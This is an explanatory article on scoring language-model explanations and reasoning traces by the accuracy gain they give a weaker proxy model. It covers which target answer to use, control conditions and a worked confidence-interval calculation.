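# Scoring Model-Written Explanations by How Much They Help a Weaker Model

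## What it means to score an explanation with a weaker model

A model-written explanation, usually called a rationale in research papers, is text in which a language model gives reasons for an answer. It may be one sentence attached to a "yes" or run to thousands of words. A reasoning trace, the long step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes while working toward its final answer, also counts as an explanation here, although the model doesn't write it for any particular reader.

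One way to grade a model-written explanation is to show it to a weaker model and check whether that model then answers better. The model that wrote the explanation is called the explainer. The weaker model is called the proxy model because it stands in for another reader, often a person. Other names for it in papers are student, simulator, receiver and evaluator.

### Why explanations are hard to grade

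An explanation can be worded correctly in many ways, unlike an arithmetic problem, which has one right answer. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to explain why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, one sentence described an adult holding a stick and the other described an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that holding a stick requires using your hands. Another worker could have made the same point in almost entirely different words.

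For years the usual automatic grade was BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the word sequences a text shares with human-written references. Camburu and colleagues first scored one worker's explanation against two others for the same pair, and it got 22.51 out of 100. Their model's explanations got 22.40, so by BLEU the model explained about as well as people do. Then they read the model's output for 100 test pairs. Among the 80 where the model had picked the right relation, they judged 34.68 percent of the explanations correct. In a sample of the human explanations, they found an error rate under 10 percent. Because the BLEU scores did not reflect this difference, they stopped using BLEU for the task.

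The references can be bad too. *WT5?!* (2020) cites a commonsense question about what you fill with ink to print. The answer is "printer", but the human-written explanation is "health complications", so overlap with it does not show that an explanation is good. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, add that when a model gives a wrong answer, BLEU favours an explanation that argues for the right answer instead of the one the model gave. Later similarity measures have not solved the problem. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, used BERTScore, which compares texts by a language model's internal representations and so can credit a paraphrase. Its correlation with whether an explanation helped people was 0.041 on one set of questions and 0.055 on another, where 1 would be perfect.

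People can read explanations and judge them, but this is slow. When Hase and colleagues acted as the readers themselves, they needed 1,800 separate responses to cover less than one percent of their data. A laboratory that wants to compare a dozen versions of a model every week cannot work that way.

### The basic test

Joshi and colleagues reprint a question from StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer: "Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disneyland?" The proxy model is first given only the question.

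```
Question: Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disneyland?
Reply with yes or no.
```

In a separate run, with no record of the first, it gets the question together with the explanation.

```
Question: Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disneyland?
Explanation: The Kremlin covers 68 acres. Disneyland covers 85 acres.
Reply with yes or no.
```

The right answer is yes. Suppose the proxy model replies no to the first prompt and yes to the second. The prompts differ only in the explanation, so it is tempting to credit the explanation with the change. On a single question that is thin evidence, since a model that guessed at random both times would make the same switch one time in four. The test therefore runs over many questions, each with its own explanation, and compares two accuracies:

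gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A question scores 1 if the explanation turns the proxy model's wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The gain is the average score across all questions. Suppose the proxy model gets 120 of 200 questions right alone. With the explanations, it corrects 36 of its 80 mistakes but changes 6 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 150 right. Accuracy rises from 60 to 75 percent, a gain of 15 percentage points. The headroom, or largest possible gain, was 40 points because the model got 40 percent of the questions wrong alone.

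The target answer, the one that counts as right, is the true answer in the Kremlin example, but other versions of the test use whatever the explainer answered, true or false.

Measured gains vary widely and can be negative. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave models 100 medical calculations, once with an empty reasoning trace and once with another model's trace, from which a third model had deleted any outright statement of the answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) got 10 percent right with the empty trace and 34 percent with a trace from the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B, a gain of 24 points. Traces from a 7-billion-parameter model lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 38 percent to 25. That result shows that readers will follow bad reasoning, although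 the reader in this case was the stronger model, the reverse of the usual test.

The results also show the effect of headroom. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), where models had to predict another model's answers, explanations added about 5 points for the strongest predictors and 11 to 12 for open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The strongest predictors had less room to improve. A gain therefore depends on both the explanation and the model that reads it.

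### Observing a reader, or asking a grader

The obvious alternative is to have a strong model grade the explanation. The grader receives the question, the answer, the explanation and a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns marks. This is quick and needs no target answer. It can also identify a specific fault, whereas the proxy model's gain shows only that something went wrong. Grading still works when the proxy model already answers every question correctly without the explanation and so cannot improve.

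The grader's output, though, is an opinion. A grader that can already state the size of the Kremlin will have trouble detecting that the explanation leaves it out. The proxy model doesn't have to detect the omission, because its answer stays wrong if it lacks the fact and the explanation doesn't supply it.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) separates the two kinds of evidence. The paper studies explanations of a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. It measures utility by giving a language model an explanation and a multiple-choice question, which the model must answer from the explanation alone. It measures writing quality by having a language model read the explanation and rate its clarity. A language model can therefore provide either kind of evidence, depending on whether it has to use the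 explanation or only rate it.

Indirect evidence suggests that explanations rated highly for quality may not be the ones that help a model answer questions. In *Can Small Language Models Help Large Language Models Reason Better?*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) scored explanations on eight criteria: factuality, relevance, logicality, consistency, coherence, fluency, naturalness and readability. Graders for the last three were given only the explanation, so a text could earn full marks there without carrying any information about the question. The researchers then sampled several explanations per question, kept the best-rated one and passed it to an 11-billion-parameter model. That model's exact-match accuracy went from 50.3 to 50.0 percent on one set of questions and from 50.7 to 50.1 on another, differences small enough to be chance. The parallel is limited because the small model wrote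 the explanations and the large one read them, and because most of the marks came from simple classifiers trained on human labels, which had agreed with the human annotators better than a large language model did. Still, if high marks picked out the explanations that help, accuracy should have risen somewhat.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reports a similar split for reward models, which are trained to grade other models' output. The grades that open reward models gave to reasoning traces diverged from how much those traces helped weaker models.

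All of this applies to people too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) had 12 people rank 120 explanations of fact-checking verdicts, with helpfulness as one of the criteria. Those rankings record which explanations people found helpful, but only a before-and-after test would show whether the explanations helped them check the claims more accurately.

### Useful, correct, faithful, plausible

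"A good explanation" can mean at least four things.

An explanation is *useful* if a reader does better at some task with it than without it, and *correct* if its statements are true and its reasoning is sound. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of the other two terms. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its answer, and *plausible* if people find it convincing.

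Usefulness and correctness often don't go together in an explanation. Joshi and colleagues asked people whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, to which the expected answer is yes. An explanation from GPT-3 or one of two smaller models put the start of the Harlem Renaissance in the late 1600s and Capone's birth in 1888. Both dates are wrong, the first by more than two centuries. Yet the explanation was useful, because most of the people who saw the question got it wrong before reading the explanation and right afterwards. Presumably, anyone who believed both dates would conclude that the books already existed in Capone's lifetime.

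In a reverse case, the explanation was accurate enough, but the majority answered wrongly after reading it. The question was whether the gods Apollo and Baldur share similar interests, and the expected answer was again yes. The explanation described Apollo as god of the sun and the arts, and Baldur as god of light and peace.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. It highlights words in its input and presents them as its reasons, but it highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. The two researchers worry more about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. For example, a judge might read a model's forecast that a defendant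 will reoffend, find the stated reasons convincing, and mistake them for the model's actual reasons.

An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, though this is unusual. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Explanations* that a complete list of a model's parameters, which nobody could read, would count as a full explanation of its behaviour.

The gain measures an explanation's usefulness only for the proxy model that took the test. Researchers disagree about whether it is also evidence of faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports the view that simulatability, or how well a reader of the explanation can predict the explainer's answers, is a special case of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that users' better performance at their own task is unrelated to faithfulness. These positions are closer than they sound,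 because Jacovi and Goldberg also list predicting the model's output among the ways to check whether an explanation matches a model's decisions. The interpretation of a gain therefore depends largely on the target answer. A reader that gets better at medical calculations has learned something about medicine, whereas predicting the explainer's answers more accurately, including its mistakes, may show that the reader has learned something about the explainer.

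### From human subjects to reasoning traces

The test was first designed for people, who predicted the second of those targets. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that research on explanations relied on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". One of their remedies was forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is true. They also allowed tests without humans, mainly for kinds of model that human experiments had already validated.

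*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) turned forward simulation into a controlled experiment. Trained undergraduates studied 16 examples of a classifier's decisions and predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The researchers compared five explanation methods, none of which wrote free text, and found few clear effects across more than 2,100 responses. The best-known method, LIME, which estimates how much each feature of the input influenced the decision, raised the students' accuracy by 11 points on tables of personal data and by 1 point on film reviews. The students' own ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

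Those figures were uncertain by about 9 or 10 points either way, and testing more students would have cost more money. Two groups replaced the students with models that same year. Hase and colleagues applied the idea to written explanations, using the language model T5 as the reader. Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability, corrects for explanations that give the answer away. Pruthi and colleagues trained a student model to imitate a teacher, providing explanations during training but not during the test. They first checked the method on film reviews in which people had marked the informative passages. After 600 reviews, the student model scored 75.5 percent without the marks and 81.5 percent when training directed its attention to the marked passages. A second way of using the same marks gave 75.2 percent, which was no improvement, so the result depended on how the student model used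 the explanation as well as on the explanation's content.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) had the reader predict the model's answers to new, related inputs, on the grounds that a good explanation should carry over to them. *ALMANACS* (2023) built a benchmark around an automated predictor, but still called human evaluation the gold standard, though too slow and expensive for routine use. Joshi and colleagues (2023) returned to human readers and tested whether explanations helped them find the true answer instead of the model's. On StrategyQA, 18 percent of the explanations led people from a wrong answer to the right one. People were wrong after reading another 35 percent, and were right both before and after reading the rest.

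The automated version has since drawn criticism too. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that model readers often make much the same predictions with or without the explanation, apparently because they solve the task from what they already know.

The explanations have also changed. In 2025 developers released open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose full traces anyone can copy into another model's prompt. Several leading closed models return only a summary, so Roytburg and colleagues left them out when they measured transfer utility, the help that partial traces give to weaker models. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) passed traces from three stronger open models (the writers) to four weaker ones (the readers). On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the weakest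 reader solved 16 percent with its own reasoning, while the writers solved between 70 and 84 percent. Given complete traces, the readers scored on average within a fifth of a percentage point of the writer. That is a very large gain, but a complete trace usually ends by stating the answer, so a reader would score just as well by copying the last line.

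## Deciding what the weaker model should predict

For the Moscow Kremlin question, the proxy model had to give the true answer to the question that the explanation was about. In other tests, the proxy model has to predict the explainer's answer to that question or to a different one, or it studies a batch of explained examples and is then tested without explanations. These tests need different data and can give the same explanation different scores.

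| Version of the test | What the proxy model gets | Target answer | What a gain supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, true answer | The question, with or without the explanation | The true answer | The explanation helps this reader do the task |
| Same question, explainer's answer | The question, with or without the explanation, but not the explainer's answer | Whatever the explainer answered, right or wrong | The explanation conveys which answer the explainer gave |
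| New question, explainer's answer | The original question, the explainer's answer to it and a related question, with or without the explanation | The explainer's answer to the related question | The explanation helps this reader anticipate the explainer |
| Explained examples | Many questions with the explainer's answers, with or without explanations, then new questions with no explanation | The explainer's answers to the new questions | Explanations of this kind teach this reader something that carries over to new cases |

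### The true answer or the explainer's answer

When the proxy model answers the same question as the explainer, the choice of target matters only if the explainer is wrong. Suppose the explainer answers that the Kremlin cannot fit inside Disneyland and explains: "The Kremlin covers 68 acres. Disneyland covers 60 acres." The proxy model answers yes on its own but no after reading this explanation.

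| Target answer | Without the explanation | With the explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer (yes) | Yes, right | No, wrong | −1 |
| Explainer's answer (no) | Yes, wrong | No, right | +1 |

The explanation contains a false figure, so it doesn't help anyone answer the question correctly. It may still be an excellent account of the explainer's answer, because a model that relied on that figure would answer no.

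With only two possible answers, scoring the proxy model against the truth and scoring it against the explainer's answers give the same result when the explainer is right and opposite results when it is wrong. The measured gain from explanations can therefore differ greatly between the two methods. Suppose the explainer gets 160 of 200 questions right. On those 160, its explanations correct 24 more of the proxy's answers than they spoil, and on the other 40 they spoil 16 more than they correct. The gain is (24 − 16) / 200, or 4 percentage points, when measured against the truth, and (24 + 16) / 200, or 20 percentage points, when measured against the explainer's answers.

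An explainer can therefore raise its gain against the truth just by being right more often, without explaining any better. Roytburg and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions that all their explainers had answered correctly, so the true answer and the explainer's answer were always the same. As a result, their score doesn't cover explanations of wrong answers.

Pal and colleagues kept the mistakes in and scored the same reasoning traces by accuracy on medical calculations and by agreement, meaning how often two models gave the same answer after reading the same trace. The agreement score is close to testing whether a model can predict the explainer's answer, although it also counts agreement between two readers. Agreement rose from 25 to 66 percent, while average accuracy was 29 percent with an empty trace and no higher than 40 percent with any kind of trace. Two models can't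 both be right more often than their average accuracy, so at least 26 of those 66 percentage points were agreement on wrong answers.

Agreement and accuracy also diverged when the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on these calculations by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Five readers of the model's traces agreed with one another 11 percent of the time before the training and 39 percent afterwards, but their accuracy stayed at about 30 percent. A researcher who measured only agreement would have concluded that the explanations had improved a great deal, while measuring only accuracy would have missed the change.

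Hase and colleagues chose the explainer's answer as their target because they wanted to know whether an explanation supports what the model does, rather than what a person would say. The set-up is slightly artificial because someone who reads an explanation in ordinary use has normally seen the answer too. The tester has to hide the answer, but the explanation often reveals it, so Hase and colleagues adjust their score for leakage.

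### A new, related question

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* avoids this problem by having the reader predict the explainer's answer to a counterfactual, an altered version of the question the explanation was written for. The reader may see the explainer's original answer because it is predicting the answer to a different question. The paper calls this criterion counterfactual simulatability. Hase and Bansal had already run this type of test with other forms of explanation, and the 2023 paper was the first to apply it to free text.

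Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the reader has learned something true about the model from the explanation, even though the explanation is wrong about penguins.

An explanation whose facts are all correct can still lead a reader to mispredict the model's other answers. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because the sandwich contains pork and people in a Muslim-majority country don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who took that reasoning at face value would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered no when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca.

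To turn this into a score, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write ten related questions for each explanation of a StrategyQA answer. Human readers then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. They found no implied answer for about 41 percent of the questions, and those dropped out. Two measures describe the rest:

precision = share of the remaining questions on which the reader's inference matches the explainer's actual answer

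generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

The researchers also measured generality because a narrow explanation can be precise and still tell the reader little. "Muslims do not consume pork" applies to fewer questions than "Humans do not consume meat". Precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 percent for GPT-4. As a check, the researchers made the models argue for the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 percent. Precision can therefore be used to distinguish a very bad explanation from an ordinary one.

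Precision doesn't show how much an explanation helps, however, because there are no predictions made without the explanation to compare it with. A reader who is right 80 percent of the time might have been right 75 percent of the time using common sense alone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds this baseline. It also describes how a badly chosen follow-up question can spoil the test. If the follow-up changes only one detail, it can't show whether the explanation captures how several factors combine. If a program inserts random words or a language model rewrites the case freely, the follow-up may be irrelevant or incoherent. It might describe a patient whose medical details contradict each other, for example. And if the follow-up strays too far from the original question, it tests knowledge that the explanation never mentioned. For example, a model might reason that a hummingbird is heavier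 than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. Whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill depends on the weight it assigns to the bill, which the explanation doesn't give.

The researchers solved this by taking follow-ups from real records. Given a description of a heart patient or an employee, they looked in the same dataset for another who differed in at most two features. They collected 7,000 such pairs and tested 18 explainers.

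Even a perfect explanation could not earn a perfect score on these pairs, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. A predictor that always gave the most common answer of Qwen3-32B, one of the explainers, would have closed 78 percent of the headroom, while the model's actual explanations closed 36 percent. Inconsistent answers therefore account for less than half of the shortfall.

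### Explanations written before and after the answer

A model can give its reasons before it answers or justify its answer afterwards. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the two orders on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. They drew 1,204 pairs of questions, each about a single passage. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered both questions in each pair and explained their first answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted the second answer, once without the explanation and once with it.

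GPT-5-mini is more capable than the three models whose answers it predicted, so the results show how much a weaker model's explanations can help a stronger model predict its answers. The figures below are gains in exact match, the share of predictions that matched the explainer's answer, ignoring minor differences in form.

| Explainer | Reasoning written before the answer | Explanation written after the answer |
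|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +24.0 | +3.2 |
| Mistral-7B | +18.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +22.3 | +4.5 |

For Llama, the reasoning corrected 332 predictions, made 43 correct ones wrong, and didn't affect whether the other 829 were correct. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the reasoning, GPT-5-mini predicted 1890. After reading in the reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it changed its prediction to "not answerable", which matched the explainer's answer.

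Two earlier comparisons, both using StrategyQA, do not support the idea that reasoning written before the answer reveals how the model reached it, while an explanation written afterwards does not. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, the order made no clear difference to precision. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by the same two researchers as the SQuAD study, explanations written afterwards did very slightly better. They improved a weaker model's predictions by an average of 31.5 points, compared with 30.2 for reasoning written first, and a stronger model's by 15.6 points, compared with 14.9.

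The SQuAD passages may account for the difference. Hong and Roth say the predictor is given the passage, but the prompt in their appendix contains only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the predictions came from that prompt, any explanation that repeated part of the passage would have given GPT-5-mini facts it otherwise lacked.

Some of their other results fit this reading. One of the six kinds of explanation they tested quoted the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer. For Llama, this gained 16.9 points. Quoting a random sentence gained 4.5 points, more than Llama's own explanations written after the answer. A predictor that could see the whole passage should have gained little from a random sentence. When another model rewrote the most influential evidence as smoother prose, the gain was only 1.7 points.

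Hong and Roth also swapped the explanations around, using one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers.

| Reasoning written by | Gain in predicting Llama | Gain in predicting Mistral | Gain in predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answers best when given that model's own reasoning, but by no more than 5 points. For Qwen, the lead over Mistral's reasoning was 0.4 points, or five questions out of 1,204. On average, another model's reasoning produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the useful information in the reasoning was therefore about the passage and the question, and would have helped GPT-5-mini predict any competent model.

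*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports much the same proportion under stricter conditions, where the substitute explanation came from a model of a different family that had given the same original answer. The model's own explanations closed 30 to 36 percent of the headroom, and the substitutes closed 1.7 to 4.3 points less. The researchers take this difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outside model lacks. The difference is a small part of the total gain, but it is the part specific to the explainer, and nobody can separate it from the rest without a swap.

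### Explained examples, then no explanation

Pruthi and colleagues compare their version of the test to graduate admissions. An applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions on them, then tries to predict decisions on new applications. The applicant should predict better if the past applications also include the committee's reasons, even though the new ones do not.

In their notation the explainer is a teacher T and the proxy model a student S. The student's accuracy is how often it gives the teacher's answer:

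A(S, T) = E[ 1{ S(x) = T(x) } ]

Here x is a test question, the expression 1{…} equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over test questions. The researchers train one student on questions and the teacher's answers, and another on the same material plus explanations. The comparison is then:

gain = A(student trained with explanations, T) − A(student trained without explanations, T)

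Withholding explanations at test time prevents the student from copying answers from them. Pruthi and colleagues checked this with highlights that deliberately gave away the teacher's label. They highlighted the first tenth of the words in each film review that the teacher had judged positive, and the next tenth in each negative one. A student that saw the highlights during the test could tell the label from their position. Tested without them, a student built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 82.8 percent after training on 1,000 reviews marked this way, compared with 91.5 percent after training without highlights.

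The protection is incomplete. An older type of network, trained on 4,000 reviews by a different method, scored 71.1 percent without highlights, 75.8 with random ones and 77.4 with the cheating ones. Some students apparently benefit from an extra training task, whatever the highlights contain. A comparison with random explanations is therefore worth running alongside one with no explanations.

Genuine explanations did better. The passages that people had marked gave the student a 6-point gain after 600 reviews. The gain shrank to 2.9 points after 1,200 reviews because the student had by then learned more from the verdicts alone. The more marks the researchers removed at random, the lower the accuracy tended to be, with a correlation of −0.72. So the score does respond to the quality of an explanation, at least in this simple sense. But people supplied both the verdicts and the marks, so the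 experiment doesn't show how well models explain themselves.

Training is not essential. Poché and colleagues put the explained examples into the proxy model's prompt and then ask about new texts without explanations.

Hong and Roth trained a student smaller than the explainers, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. At test time it saw the passage and the new question but no explanation. Training on reasoning that Llama wrote before answering raised the student's exact match by 15.3 points. This gain suggests more strongly than the GPT-5-mini result did that the reasoning contains more than useful quotations, because the student already had the passage. Quoted sentences had helped GPT-5-mini a lot, but training on them lowered the student's score by 1 point when they came from Llama and left it unchanged when they came from Mistral. With Mistral as the teacher, however, reasoning written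 before the answer helped less than explanations written afterwards, raising the score by 3.3 points compared with 4.3.

This version is also limited in practice because it produces one score for a whole batch of explanations and cannot identify which of them helped. A laboratory can use it to compare two ways of explaining, but not to grade each explanation.

### Reading a gain as quality

Whichever target the tester chooses, treating the gain as a measure of how good the explanations are requires five assumptions.

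1. The proxy model uses the explanation. Poché and colleagues found that model readers can bypass it, and in that case a gain near zero says little about whether the explanation was any good.

2. The gain comes from the reasoning and not from a stated answer. The danger is greatest when the proxy model answers the very question that the explanation is about. A new question reduces it, but an explanation can still contain the answer to a neighbouring question about the same passage.

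3. The target answer is the right one for the claim. A gain in predicting the explainer's answers, for example, can come mostly from facts about the task, as the swapped explanations showed.

4. Other proxy models would rank the explanations alike. When Hong and Roth repeated the Llama predictions with DeepSeek-R1, all six kinds of explanation came out in the same order, although the gain from quoted sentences dropped from 16.9 points to 3.9. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives a less reassuring result. Its five readers ranged from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. After the researchers had trained the explainers, the explanations helped the weak readers and made the strong ones less accurate.

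5. What helps the proxy model helps the intended reader. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* the two model readers gained about 15 and 30 points. The 28 people who took part, working with a subset of the explanations, went from 61.4 percent to 63.4.

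## Running the test and computing the gain

A tester can check some of these assumptions during the test by showing the proxy model other texts in place of the explanation. This takes planning because every run must use the same questions and prompt. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the questions. Each needs a known target answer. Some serve only for trying out prompts and the rest only for scoring. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from what used to be the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, counts mixing the two among the most common and consequential mistakes. It is also a mistake to run the proxy model once and keep only the questions it got wrong. A model that guesses yes or no at random would score 0 percent on those questions in the first run and about 50 percent in the next, with no help from any explanation.

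2. Collect the explanations, one per question, before the proxy model sees anything. Every condition then uses the same fixed text. The explainer's own answer goes on file with each explanation.

3. Fix the prompt, which must stay the same apart from the explanation. This includes deciding how many tokens (word fragments) the proxy model may write and whether it must answer at once or may reason first, which Cheng and colleagues treat as two separate conditions.

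4. Run every condition on the same questions with the same settings, starting each question in a fresh context. A small trial batch catches most errors cheaply. NAAIMES recommends keeping every reply and noting which company served the model, since the same model can perform differently from one provider to another.

5. Extract the answers and mark them against the target, reading a sample of the replies by eye.

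6. Compute the gain and its uncertainty from a table with one row per question. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, offers a free program that turns such a table into a difference, an interval and a significance test.

### How much the prompt matters

Poché and colleagues changed the layout of their prompt by placing the explanatory material next to the examples it belonged to, putting numerical importance values into words, and asking for one prediction at a time. Scores rose significantly for eight of ten types of prompt, but the ranking stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two layouts. When they then told the proxy model explicitly to simulate the other model, scores generally fell. So a tester who edits the prompt has to rerun the baseline too, and should be cautious about comparing raw scores from papers with different prompts.

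A prompt that suits one proxy model may not suit another. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, used 120 maths problems to compare ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a prompt that asks for very terse steps. The terse prompt raised a small Phi model's score from 83 to 98 but lowered a Qwen model's from 88 to 56. The study compared ways of reasoning rather than explanations, but tuning a prompt on one proxy model and reusing it on another carries the same risk.

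The tester can measure how much a particular wording matters by adding it as another condition. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) does this for politeness, with ten runs of each question in each tone and a question-by-question comparison.

### What to compare the explanation with

A gain over the plain question could have several causes besides good reasoning. Each condition below isolates one of these causes, again using the Moscow Kremlin question.

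| Condition | What the proxy model gets | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The question alone | How often the model is right already |
| Explanation without the question | The two areas, then "Reply with yes or no" | Whether the text alone gives away the answer |
| Bare answer | The question and "The answer is yes" | Whether the reasons add anything to a stated answer |
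| Another question's explanation | The question and an explanation about Apollo and Baldur | Whether any text that reads like an explanation would help |
| Filler of equal length | The question and an encyclopedia passage about Moscow | Whether extra words on the topic would help |
| Human-written explanation | The question and a person's reasons | What a competent explanation does for this reader |

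If the explanation prompt also contains worked examples, the baseline prompt must contain them too. Otherwise, the measured gain will include the effect of the examples as well as that of the explanations. Poché and colleagues therefore match each explanation prompt with its own baseline.

The same problem arises when the proxy model has no chance to reason before giving its baseline answer. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had models answer multiple-choice questions either directly or after reading a fixed piece of reasoning. In one set-up, accuracy was 49.9 percent without the reasoning and 84.2 percent with it. But when a model read its own reasoning, it did about as well as when it reasoned and answered in a single run. Part of a 34-point gain over a direct answer may therefore be improvement the proxy model could have achieved by reasoning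 on its own. A second baseline, in which the proxy model reasons before answering but sees no explanation, would show how much.

A quick way to check for answer leakage is to leave out the question, as *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) does in one of its manipulations. Two sentences giving the areas of the Kremlin and Disneyland don't reveal which is supposed to fit inside which, so a proxy model that sees only those sentences should do no better than chance. A high score may not mean the answer leaked, though, because long explanations often restate the question.

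If the proxy model always copies the explainer's stated answer, no explanation can help it more than the bare answer, "The answer is yes." So if the two gains are equal, the test has not detected a benefit from the reasons, but they may still have one. It also helps to delete the stated answer from the explanation. When Wang and Wei did this, they removed between 3 and 11 percent of the words, and accuracy dropped by about half a percentage point on one set of questions, with no detectable drop on two others.

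An explanation borrowed from another question keeps the style of a real one but loses its relevance, so any gain that remains comes from something general, such as prompting the weaker model to reason in steps. For yes-or-no questions, the tester should borrow equally from questions answered yes and questions answered no. Otherwise the borrowed conclusions will favour one answer.

For filler, Wang and Wei used Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of roughly the same length, which produced almost no gain. They also scrambled the real reasoning. Accuracy was 83.5 percent when they shuffled its sentences and 69.6 percent when they shuffled all its words, and even the shuffled words kept more than half of the full gain. So an explanation can beat every alternative in the table even if the proxy model didn't follow it as an argument.

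The human-written explanation is a reference point. If it brings no gain either, even though a careful person wrote it, the problem is probably the question or the proxy model. Human explanations are not an upper limit, though. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested whether a model could make the same prediction from only the words people had highlighted as justifying a label. On five of six datasets, the highlights did worse by this measure with the most accurate of four models than with simpler ones.

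### Replies without a clean answer

Suppose the proxy model gives an unusable reply, such as "It depends", to 16 of 200 questions without explanations and to 2 of 200 with them. The scoring program marks all of these replies wrong. If the model would have answered half of those questions correctly when pressed, its measured accuracy is 4 points too low without explanations and 0.5 points too low with them. This adds 3.5 points to the gain only because the explanations made the model commit to an answer more often.

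Token limits can distort scores more. Zhang and Zhang gave the Phi model 60 problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and asking for concise reasoning raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 40. On 13 of the problems, the model had run out of tokens under the original prompt but finished under the concise one, and 12 of those answers went from wrong to right. On the other 47, two answers improved and two got worse, so the entire net gain came from replies that the model could now finish. An explanation that shortens the proxy model's working could raise its accuracy in the same way, which is a real benefit but little evidence that the model learned anything.

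The program that extracts answers can also count too many replies as correct. Zhang and Zhang's program accepted a matching number from the middle of the model's working. On a later set of 60 problems, one of the researchers checked whether each reply gave the right final answer, and the gain became smaller and could no longer be distinguished from chance.

Some researchers leave out failed replies. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, for example, divides the number of correct answers by the number of successful responses. This keeps bad formatting from lowering a model's score, but the two conditions may then be scored on different questions. It is safer to report the number of failures in each condition and compute the gain twice, once with failures marked wrong and once only on questions with a usable answer in both conditions.

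### A worked example

A tester runs 200 questions with and without explanations and sorts them by the two results.

| | Right with the explanation | Wrong with the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong without it | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 90/200, or 45 percent, to 130/200, or 65 percent. The gain depends only on the questions that changed:

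gain = (50 − 10) / 200 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points

The proxy model got 110 questions wrong on its own, so the headroom was 55 points. Dividing the gain by the headroom gives the recovered headroom:

recovered headroom = 20 / 55 = 36 percent

To find the uncertainty, the tester goes back to the single scores. Fifty questions score 1, ten score −1 and the other 140 score 0. Their variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score:

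variance = 60/200 − 0.20² = 0.26

standard error = √(0.26 / 200) = 0.036

95% interval = 20 ± 1.96 × 3.6, or about 13 to 27 points

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gain and the gain the tester would find with an unlimited supply of similar questions. This calculation is a paired analysis because it compares the two results for each question before averaging. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends paired analysis whenever two sets of results use the same questions.

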